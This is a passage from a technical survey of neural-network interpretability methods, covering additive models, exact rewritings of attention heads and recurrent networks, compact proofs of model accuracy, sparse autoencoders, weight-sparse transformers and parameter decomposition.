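| Model | Curve for x1 | Curve for x2 | Largest fall in score if each input can move by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | rises | rises | 0.2 |
| 2·x1 | rises steeply | flat | 0.2 |
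| 5·x1 − 3·x2 | rises very steeply | falls | 0.8 |

A doctor who reads the last model's plots might conclude that high values of x2 are protective. The plots describe that model correctly, but the data gives no reason to prefer it to the others. Formal verification can't determine which model to prefer either. It can prove the bounds in the last column, but the 0.8 comes from inputs where x1 and x2 move in opposite directions, which never happens in the data.

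Real features are rarely identical, but strongly correlated ones cause a milder version of the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues train several models and overlay their curves. Where the curves disagree, the data hasn't determined their shape. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data has determined it, because the models share a training method that may favour the same curves.

Correlation also complicates one use they propose. In a model that predicts reoffending, they found that the curve for race raised the predicted risk for Black defendants, and they suggest setting it to zero after training. They warn that leaving race out before training would probably spread the bias to correlated features. But if those features' curves already contain part of the effect after training with race included, setting the race curve to zero won't remove that part.

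### Plots of raw pixels

Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models are interpretable only if their features are. An additive model of a 28 × 28 image has 784 curves, each showing how the brightness of one pixel affects the score. As Barbiero and colleagues point out, the intensity of a single pixel is irrelevant to telling cats from dogs. If the cat moves slightly to the left, its ear falls on different pixels, which have different curves. A KAN has the same problem, because its first layer also takes individual pixels as input. The image KAN in the compute comparison above has 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, which makes 101,632 curves.

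A designer can instead compute named concepts from the image and give those to the additive model. The curves then have readable labels, though leakage can still make a label misleading. Agarwal and colleagues suggest something similar, using features that another network has learned.

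## Rewriting a trained network in other coordinates

The concept, rule-based and additive models in the previous sections are readable because people designed them that way before training. Most trained networks weren't designed to be readable, but researchers who want to check one can try to rewrite it. If the rewriting is exact, anything they prove about the new form also holds for the original.

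The XOR network in the first section allowed two kinds of exact rewriting, reordering its hidden units and rescaling them. Transformers allow many more because in some places they apply one matrix after another with no nonlinear function in between.

### Inserting a matrix and its inverse

An attention head in a transformer moves information between positions in a text. Its query and key matrices, Q and K, determine how much each position attends to the others. Its value and output matrices, V and O, determine what it copies. If the row of numbers x describes the position the head copies from, the head multiplies xVO by an attention weight and adds the result to the hidden state.

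Now take any invertible matrix R, and replace V with VR and O with R⁻¹O. The two new factors cancel, because VR · R⁻¹O = VO. Here is an example in which R has rows (2, 1) and (3, 2), and R⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−3, 2):

```
          original       rewritten

V          1   0          2   1
           0   2          6   4

O          3   0          6  -1
           0   1         -9   2

VO         3   0          3   0
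           0   2          0   2
```

All eight weights change, but the product stays the same. For the input (1, 0), the internal values are (1, 0) in the original and (2, 1) in the rewritten version, and both versions output (3, 0). The head appears to have one channel for each input in the original, but both inputs feed both channels in the rewritten version. Nothing in training favors either version, so a single weight in V or O means nothing until someone justifies a choice of coordinates.

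The same applies to Q and K, since the attention score depends only on the product QKᵀ. A head with d internal dimensions leaves d² numbers free in each of the two choices of R. (Many current language models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and for them only some choices of R are exact for Q and K.)

*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023) uses this kind of freedom to argue against interpreting single units. Even if unit 37 of a network responds to a particular grandmother's face, there may be an equivalent network in which no single unit does. This is a good argument about the inside of an attention head, but it is weaker for hidden units with a nonlinear function, because R and R⁻¹ cancel across a ReLU only if R just reorders units and rescales them by positive numbers.

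*Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) recounts an older theorem about networks with one hidden layer that uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. Unless some units are redundant, two such networks of the same size compute the same function only if they differ at most in the order and signs of their hidden units. A network with ten hidden units then has about 3.7 billion equivalent weight settings, but all of them contain the same ten units. The function therefore determines the hidden units up to order and sign, but it doesn't similarly determine the internal directions of an attention head. Even so, a hidden unit may not match anything a person can name.

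For these networks, Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that picks one standard version from each set of equivalent ones. It merges redundant units (2·tanh(x) + 3·tanh(x) becomes 5·tanh(x)), flips signs so that incoming weights are positive, and sorts the units by weight. Two networks compute the same function exactly when their standard versions match. This makes networks comparable, but sorting units by weight doesn't make a network easier to understand.

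### Singular vectors of the combined matrices

Studying only the products VO and QKᵀ avoids the choice of R altogether. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each piece reads the input along a direction u_i, multiplies the result by a strength σ_i, and writes it along a direction v_i. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. In the example above, applying the method to either version of the head gives strengths of 3 and 2 and recovers the two original channels. If both strengths were 3, any perpendicular pair of directions would work equally well, so the method determines the coordinates only when the strengths differ.

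Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this to small transformers that output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They multiplied QKᵀ by the matrices that turn numbers into hidden states. This gives a 64 × 64 table of how strongly each number attends to each other number, which stays the same when the internal coordinates change. On average, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is 13, so the first component describes nearly the whole table. That component hardly depends on the attending number and rises steadily with the number receiving attention. The head therefore attends more to larger numbers, giving each one about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

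The method works well here because one piece dominates. When many pieces matter, requiring them to be perpendicular can prevent them from matching the features the network uses, which need not be perpendicular.

### Turning recurrent networks into programs

A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and updates a hidden state h. When the update is linear, it has the form

h_new = W·h + V·x + b

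Here V is the matrix applied to the new item x. For any invertible matrix A, changing the state from h to A·h leaves the network's behavior the same if the weights become AWA⁻¹, AV and Ab and the output layer undoes A. Training starts from random weights, so which of these equivalent versions it produces is largely arbitrary. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) choose a simpler version by applying five steps in a fixed order in *Opening the AI black box*.

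| Step | Effect |
|---|---|
| Whitening | evens out the hidden state's variation across directions, which makes the next step numerically stable |
| Jordan normal form | brings W as close to diagonal as possible, so the hidden values interact little |
| Toeplitz | uses the remaining freedom to simplify V |
| De-biasing | moves part of b into the output layer's bias |
| Quantization | rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number |

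One of their networks adds the last five numbers in a list. Without these steps, the program they extract from it has starting values such as 198 and 483 and updates such as next_a = −b + c + 190. With them, each of five variables passes its value to the next, and the output is a + b + c + d + e.

Their system, MIPS, turns a simplified network into a program by first looking for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. For example, if a state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the values encode 1, 2, 4 and 5. MIPS then tabulates how these numbers change at each step and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

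MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 small tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, failed to solve from examples. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded tasks that their recurrent networks couldn't learn perfectly. MIPS failed when noise put wrong entries in the table, or when a network stored a continuous quantity instead of whole numbers, as in tasks that involve finding the most frequent number so far.

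A program is much easier to verify than a network. For binary addition, MIPS rediscovered the schoolbook method of carrying a digit, and Michaud and colleagues used the verification language Dafny to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network the program came from. The changes of coordinates are exact, but rounding the weights and grouping the hidden states are not, so the program's agreement with the network has only been tested. A developer who wants the guarantee has to run the program instead of the network.

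### One linear formula for each region

We can also rewrite a ReLU network as an affine decision structure, which has no units and gives the same output as the network on every input. Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the rest of the network is linear. The XOR network f has two linear pieces, as an earlier section showed, and the other XOR network, g, has three. With s = x1 + x2, g outputs 0 when s is below 0, s when s is between 0 and 1, and 2 − s when s is above 1. An affine decision structure is a tree or diagram of such tests, with a linear formula plus a constant at the end of each path.

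The difficulty is size. With n units there are up to 2^n on/off patterns, and although many of them never occur, the number that do can still grow exponentially with depth. Take the function

t(x) = 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5)

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the second. If one copy of t feeds into another, the result rises and falls twice, and each further copy doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten copies use 20 units and need 1,024 formulas. Thirty copies use 60 units and need more than a billion. An exact rewriting can therefore be much less readable than the original, even though each of its formulas is simple. Robustness verifiers, which a later section covers, split the same cases but only where a proof needs them.

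### Bilinear layers

Designers can avoid this growth in the number of cases by replacing the ReLU with multiplication. In a bilinear layer, each hidden value is the product of two linear functions of the input. Many current language models already use a similar gated layer, in which the output of one of the two linear functions also goes through a smooth nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) remove the nonlinear function in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*.

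Any output of a bilinear layer without biases is then a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which has the form xᵀMx for a symmetric matrix M. Eigendecomposition rewrites it exactly as

xᵀMx = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

where the directions v_i are perpendicular and have length 1. Each term depends on the input along only one direction, so no interactions remain between the terms.

One bilinear unit can compute (x1 − x2)², the formula that the two-layer KAN used for XOR. Two units can compute the same function in the form x1·(x1 − 2·x2) + x2·x2, with quite different weights. Both versions give the same M, with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the direction for the eigenvalue 2 is (1, −1)/√2. A reader can see from these eigenvalues and this direction that the output depends only on the difference between the inputs, whichever weights training found.

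In image classifiers for handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues mattered. Keeping only a few directions for each digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, and the most important directions were similar across training runs. Pearce and colleagues also found directions that responded to stray pixels at the edges of the images. Without running the classifier on any images, they used these directions to construct patterns that made it fail. This is good evidence that researchers can find faults in a small network by examining its weights.

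Language models are harder because the method needs a meaningful output to decompose. A digit classifier has ten, but a layer in the middle of a language model has no labelled outputs. Pearce and colleagues instead used features from sparse autoencoders, which are described at the end of this section. For most of these features, two directions were enough to approximate the feature's value when it was active, with a correlation above 0.75. The method also rewrites only one layer at a time. Two stacked bilinear layers give a polynomial of degree four, and each further layer doubles the degree.

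### Removing layer normalization

Layer normalization causes a different problem. It subtracts the mean of the hidden state and divides by its standard deviation at several points in each transformer layer. Neighbouring matrices can absorb the subtraction but not the division, because the standard deviation changes with every input.

Suppose two components of a model add (2, −2) and (1, −1) to the hidden state. The total is (3, −3), its standard deviation is 3, and normalization divides by that to give (1, −1). A common attribution method keeps the divisor fixed at 3 and credits the second component with a third of the result. But if we delete that component, the total becomes (2, −2), the divisor becomes 2, and the result is still (1, −1), so the component has no real effect on it.

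In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and found that the attributions were off by 49% of the average effect. They then replaced each standard deviation with a fixed average and briefly retrained the model. This made the final step from hidden state to scores linear, so the error fell to zero.

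Removing all of a model's normalization at once ruins the model, but it can be removed one piece at a time if the model is trained for a while after each removal. Heimersheim (2024) did this for GPT-2 Small in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Later work made the method work for GPT-2 XL as well by adding a penalty that keeps the hidden state's standard deviation similar across positions.

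The table compares how much performance models lose with these changes and with bilinear layers. The baseline for GPT-2 is the same model, fine-tuned for just as long with its normalization intact.

| Change | Model | Parameters | Extra loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear layers, same training data | children's-story model | 30 million | 0.016 |
| Bilinear layers, same training time | children's-story model | 30 million | 0.001 |
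| Bilinear layers, by fine-tuning | TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | about 0.05 |
| No layer normalization | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 0.067 |
| No layer normalization | GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.025 |

Pearce and colleagues trained bilinear models of up to 335 million parameters from scratch. The gap for TinyLlama was still shrinking when they stopped fine-tuning, but longer training did not close the gap for GPT-2. All these models are very small by the standards of 2026. Baroni and colleagues had to retune their method considerably for the larger versions of GPT-2.

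On the Pile, a broad collection of text, GPT-2 XL without normalization has an average loss of 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, although the median losses are nearly the same (1.09 and 1.01). A few sequences appear to cause the whole difference in the average, and it disappears when the researchers exclude text with tokens that never occur in the fine-tuning data. Dividing by the standard deviation limits the size of the vector that reaches the output layer, so removing this step removes a safeguard against extreme predictions. The modified models were also overconfident on ordinary text.

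Both changes produce a new model that only resembles the old one, so neither is an exact rewriting. Removing normalization also doesn't help every method. Attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of swapping one activation for another, was no more accurate on the modified GPT-2 Small than on the original.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Gross and colleagues propose judging an explanation of a network by the proof it makes possible, rather than by eye, as people usually do. Running a network on every input proves its accuracy on a finite task, but a correct explanation should allow a shorter proof.

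Their test case was the transformer that finds the largest of four numbers. It has one layer, one attention head, no layer normalization, and 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 such models, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output.

| Proof | What it relies on | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
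|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | the head averages what it copies | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | also, larger numbers get more attention | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared numbers | the same | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The cubic proof works because an average can't be more extreme than the things it averages. The proof shows that the model is right about (5, 17, 40, 23) by checking simpler inputs that keep the maximum and the last number, such as (5, 5, 40, 23) and (17, 17, 40, 23). Each simpler input is used to check many others, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The guaranteed accuracy is slightly lower than the true accuracy because when a simpler input fails, the proof can't count any input that relies on it, even if the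 model gets that input right.

The sub-cubic proofs save more computation by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike and assuming the worst case for them. The correction in the third row reduces the looseness that comes from separately bounding terms that share an input, as in additive models with interactions.

A mistaken explanation can't make these guarantees false, because the proof assumes that any unexplained part does as much damage as possible. A bad explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Proofs that relied on the explanation's claim that the attention table is close to a single singular piece generally gave tighter bounds for models that fit this claim more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

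Worst-case error bounds become very loose when errors pass through several matrices. Gross and colleagues could approximate the full attention table with little error. But when they approximated each of the matrices that make it up, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. In practice the small errors don't line up, but nobody has a short argument for why. This is a bad sign for deep networks, where errors pass through many more matrices.

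### Testing two accounts of group operations

Compact proofs have also helped settle a disagreement about how small trained networks combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Researchers had published two different accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. Groups of hidden units store a small set of vectors, and each reordering of the objects also reorders these vectors.

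There are 120 reorderings and therefore 14,400 inputs. To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues build an idealized network that follows it exactly, then bound how far the real network can differ. If the idealized network scores the right answer at least 8 points above every other answer, and the real network's margin can differ by at most 5, the real network must be right too. Because of the symmetry in their explanation, one run of the idealized network gives its margin for all 14,400 inputs.

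The researchers tested 100 networks and used the new explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. The saving is small here but would grow with the number of reorderings. The guarantee was close to zero for about half the networks. Many of these departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, so the low guarantees helped them find where the explanation was incomplete.

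One of the earlier accounts, which describes when a unit treats several reorderings alike, gave a guarantee of zero for every network. This doesn't refute the account, since Wu and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in translating it into a proof. Its proponents had supported it by changing activations inside a network and observing the effects. But those experiments are weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which the account can't be true.

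Researchers have since applied compact proofs to other arithmetic tasks but not to large language models. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main bottleneck is that people still write the proofs by hand. The circuit search in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the related step of proving that a circuit agrees with the full model over a continuous range of inputs.

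### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers who study large language models mostly use coordinates that they learn from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and writes each activation vector h as a sum of a few of them:

h = Σ_i a_i d_i + e

Only a few of the coefficients a_i are non-zero for any input, and people try to name each direction d_i by looking at the texts that activate it. The error e is whatever the sum misses. A transcoder similarly predicts a whole layer's output from its input, using units that are mostly inactive.

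Neither method needs concept labels or any change to the model, but the result is approximate. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on one layer of their 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the last. The normalized squared reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, and at 0.15 the error is still 39% as long as the activation. The average correlation between the learned features and their two-direction approximations rose from 0.17 to 0.59, which means the features came to fit the layer's weights much better. The reconstruction error hardly changed as this fit improved, so a low error is a poor sign that the features are the ones the layer computes.

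If researchers drop e, they are studying a different function from the model's. If they keep it, the sum is exact, but the unexplained part stays in the computation, like the residual in Steerling-8B. A proof about the original model would need to bound the error on every input, whereas researchers normally measure its average over a sample of text. The error may be larger on inputs unlike that sample, which are often the inputs a safety check is meant to cover. Parameter decomposition, which the next section describes, splits the weights instead of the activations.

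## Sparse weights and weights split into components

A sparse autoencoder gives a network's activations new coordinates but leaves its weight matrices unchanged, with nearly every entry non-zero. Someone who wants to know how the network computes each layer's activations from the previous layer's still has to work through those matrices. Some researchers have tried training a new network with so few non-zero weights that a person can follow the connections. Others have tried splitting an existing network's weights into pieces, only a few of which matter for any given input.

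### Training with most weights at zero

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes small transformers trained on Python code with most of their weights held at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. According to the superposition hypothesis, which motivated the work, an ordinary (dense) network represents more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. Weight sparsity makes this difficult because each neuron has only a few connections.

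Training works as usual, except that after every update the procedure keeps the entries of each weight matrix that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two, the weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, −0.7) become (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7). Later updates still change the zeroed weights, so the third weight can return if an update makes it larger in magnitude than one of the two kept. The network starts out dense, and the number of weights kept usually shrinks over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues also limit activations at certain points in the network, where at most a quarter can be non-zero. One table stays dense. It records how strongly each token predicts the next, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

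Making a model sparser without changing its size gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

### Finding a circuit by pruning

To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two continuations of some Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A circuit consists of nodes and the non-zero weights between them, called edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the hidden state.

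Every node gets an on/off switch. A node that is switched off outputs its average value over the training data, whatever the input, which researchers call mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + k · (number of nodes left on)

where k sets how strongly it favours small circuits. A switch has no useful gradient because it jumps between two values, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The result is the smallest circuit it can find with a task loss of 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

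This procedure tests whether the circuit is sufficient, since the circuit has to do the task with everything else switched off. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit, and the rest of the model did much worse at the task. They also pruned a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given task loss.

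### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, two neurons respond to quotation marks. The numbers in this table are simplified.

| Token | "Quote detector" | "Quote type" |
|---|---|---|
| opening double quote | 1 | +1 |
| opening single quote | 1 | −1 |
| anything else | 0 | 0 |

The first neuron determines where a later attention head attends, and the second determines what it copies. When the string is about to end, the head attends to the opening quotation mark and copies its type to the current position. A positive copied value makes a double quote more likely, and a negative one a single quote.

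In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high. A nested list with two open brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, compared with 0.1 for a flat list of the same length. But a nested list of 40 tokens averages only 0.05, so the circuit should mistake it for a flat one. The full model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite error.

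The bracket result is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the explanation predicted failures on inputs that weren't used to find it. However, Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they studied closely because they seemed simple, and spent about a day of work on each. For the bracket circuit, they also removed some parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

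A circuit can pass the sufficiency test even if it isn't what the model normally uses. Suppose one node adds 5 to the score for an answer and another subtracts 5. Switching off both leaves the score unchanged, so both look irrelevant, but switching off only the second raises the score by 5. A pruning procedure that chooses among thousands of nodes can therefore produce the target answers by removing one node from such a pair and keeping the other.

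Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found this kind of error in practice. He trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that they have smaller circuits than dense ones. He then pruned a model for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had never learned such a rule. The normal task, choosing "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes.

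Another test used prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right pronoun matches the first name's gender. The two names always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could succeed either by tracking the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when both names had the same gender, whereas the original model gave it 81% on average.

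Drori mostly switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average because this gave smaller circuits, though he suspects averages would have been more faithful. He stresses that his results count against the pruning method, not sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing. This stricter test requires that an irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text, and that values with the same supposed meaning are interchangeable.

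### Explaining single weights

If a sparse model is readable, researchers should be able to explain its weights without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026). To explain a weight, they set it to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model for short programs that pick out those tokens. They used the best of 100 programs as the explanation.

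Each explanation got two scores, both based on the increase in loss from removing a weight. Recovery is the share of that increase that disappears when the weight is restored only at the places its program picks out. Inverse is the share that disappears when the weight is restored everywhere else. For example, removing one weight from the Python model raised its loss by 0.00042 nats. The program for this weight picks out the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only at those words removed the whole increase (100% recovery), and restoring it everywhere else removed none of it (0% inverse).

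A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 75%, inverse is at most 25%, and the program selects no more than half of all tokens. Without the last condition, a program that selects every token would pass. The strictest version of the test also required the average score to meet the thresholds reliably on ten new samples of text.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the program | Passed the strictest test |
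|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

(The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match these results.)

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The rate in the sparse one is about six times as high. The rates varied by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the programs, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

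All these rates exclude weights that are exactly zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that zeros need no explanation, so most parameters of a sparse model are interpretable if zeros are counted. But that share mainly reflects how sparse the model is. In a model with 99% zeros, explaining 15% of the other weights raises the share only from 99% to 99.15%.

An explanation of this kind also describes when a weight matters, but not what it does. Most of the programs check whether the current token is on a short list. They can't easily express conditions such as "inside an open string", so some of the unexplained weights may have a clear role that the test can't detect.

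### Bridges to dense models

According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They expect sparse models never to match the most capable systems. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this compute requirement "terrible". He also considers having to pretrain a special model a downside, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean.

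Gao and colleagues try to explain an existing dense model with a sparse one by using bridges, which are maps between the two models' hidden states. They train the sparse model together with the bridges, placing an encoder and a decoder before each attention or feedforward step. The encoder converts the dense state into a sparse one by applying a linear map and keeping only the largest values. The decoder, which is linear, converts it back.

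Each map is trained to predict the other model's hidden state. Training also penalises hybrids that start in one model and finish in the other if their final predictions differ from the dense model's. With L places to switch, there are about 2^L possible hybrids, so training covers only those that switch once.

A researcher can then change one readable channel of the sparse model and translate the change:

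change in dense state = s · (new value − old value) · d

where d is the decoder's vector for that channel and s is a strength between 0 and 1. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues gave a four-layer dense model a string that began with a double quote. They moved the sparse model's "quote type" channel to its value for a single quote and applied the translated change to the dense model. Its probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the other experiment, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, but less strongly.

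These experiments show that two hand-picked channels correspond to directions that the dense model uses. The dense model may still compute those directions differently from the sparse one, because training only requires the two models' hidden states and final predictions to match. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary.

### Splitting a trained network's weights

Parameter decomposition takes a dense network and writes its weights as a sum of components, only a few of which should be necessary for any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in January 2025. Each APD component was as large as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced APD with SPD, which needs less compute. In a forum post on the paper, they call APD impractical because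 it needs too much compute and is sensitive to training settings.

The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Like SPD, it splits each weight matrix W into simple pieces called subcomponents:

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Subcomponent c reads the input along the direction v_c and writes along u_c, and Δ is the part of the matrix that the subcomponents leave out. Unlike singular value decomposition, VPD doesn't require perpendicular directions and can use more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

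For each input, a separate network estimates the causal importance g_c of every subcomponent, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (essential). Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a number m_c between g_c and 1, so an essential subcomponent stays whole and an unneeded one can shrink by any amount or disappear. The network's output should stay the same for every permitted choice of these numbers. This requirement rules out the cancellation problem from the pruned circuits. If two subcomponents cancel, removing only one of them changes the output, so both count as important.

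Trying every combination would take too long. SPD therefore draws the numbers m_c at random, and VPD also searches for the combination that does the most damage. Its training objective has five terms, which serve four aims:

| Aim | How training pursues it |
|---|---|
| The pieces add up to the original weights | Δ makes up the difference, and a penalty keeps it small |
| Each input needs few pieces | a penalty on the total importance |
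| Unneeded pieces can go in any combination | penalties on the output error under random and under worst-case removal |
| Each piece does one simple thing | a penalty on pieces that many inputs need |

### A case with a known answer

The XOR network from the first section shows why the last penalty is needed. Its first-layer weight matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so one hidden unit detects the input (1, 0) and the other detects (0, 1). But we can also write the matrix as a single component that computes x1 − x2 and sends it to both units with opposite signs.

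| Input | Pieces needed if there is one | Pieces needed if there is one per unit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | none |
| (1, 0) | the only piece | the first |
| (0, 1) | the only piece | the second |
| (1, 1) | none | none |

Both versions add up to the original matrix, and both involve two uses of a piece in total over the four inputs, so the penalty on total importance is the same for each. The last penalty adds log2(1 + n) for each use of a piece, where n is the number of inputs that need it. This comes to 2 · log2(3) ≈ 3.2 for the single piece and 2 · log2(2) = 2 for the two separate pieces, so training favours the version that matches the two detectors.

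Bushnaq and colleagues give a larger example of the same problem, a toy network that packs 64 known circuits into layers only 21 units wide. The circuits form groups of eight, and each group adds up to a single piece. Without the last penalty, a method could stop at eight pieces instead of finding all 64 circuits. This example is theoretical, but they also saw signs of the same failure in real decompositions, where some pieces took part in two unrelated computations.

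### How much of a language model the pieces recover

The largest model Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that represents its vocabulary. VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. The model used about 10,000 of these in total and needed an average of 205 per token.

The table shows the model's loss when different sets of pieces remain, always without the leftover Δ. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

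| Pieces that remain | Loss in nats | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

All the subcomponents together reproduce the model almost perfectly. But a reader wants to look only at the few that matter for a given input, and using only those performs about as well as the original model did after roughly a tenth of its training.

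Worst-case removal does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the most harmful combination, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160, when the predictions no longer resembled the original model's. The search could remove only pieces that VPD had marked as unneeded, so removing some combinations of these pieces does change this model's predictions substantially. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable. In a comment on Drori's post, one of the researchers behind parameter decomposition explains that an unrestricted search can break even a faithful explanation by exploiting random noise.

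The pieces seem useful for finding out how the model works. Bushnaq and colleagues traced attention computations that span several heads, and they edited the model's weights by hand to change how it predicts emotions. With the same number of active parts, VPD also reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. But VPD trains on the final output, whereas transcoders normally train on one layer at a time, and VPD no longer had a clear lead when both were trained with the same objective.

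Decomposing a much larger model would take a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey) reduces the compute needed by looking only for components that process chosen inputs, such as a single prompt or code in one language. One large catch-all component handles everything else. This suits an auditor with a specific question, though the catch-all component is still as hard to understand as the original network.

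### Sparse weight decomposition

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, proposed a cheaper way to split a trained matrix. They approximate W by a product of two sparse matrices, A and B:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K non-zero entries in A and B together

Here h is an activation vector that the matrix receives when the model processes a sample of text. Each intermediate unit is connected to a few inputs by a column of A and to a few outputs by a row of B. Unlike VPD, the method needs no second network to determine which units matter, and a circuit search can switch the units on and off directly.

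The circuits are small because the factors are sparse. Yan and colleagues compared their method with two factorizations that reproduce W exactly, one of them singular value decomposition. Each unit in these factorizations connects to almost every input and output. In GPT-2 Small, the exact factorizations needed more connections than the sparse factors to preserve the same behaviour.

The error in the weights is large. For one matrix of GPT-2 Small, with 75% fewer non-zero entries, AB differs from W by 41.5% of W's overall size. A version that fits only the weights, ignoring activations, reduces this to 36.6% but predicts text less well. The first version's errors are in directions the model seldom uses, which helps on typical text but doesn't limit the error on unusual inputs.

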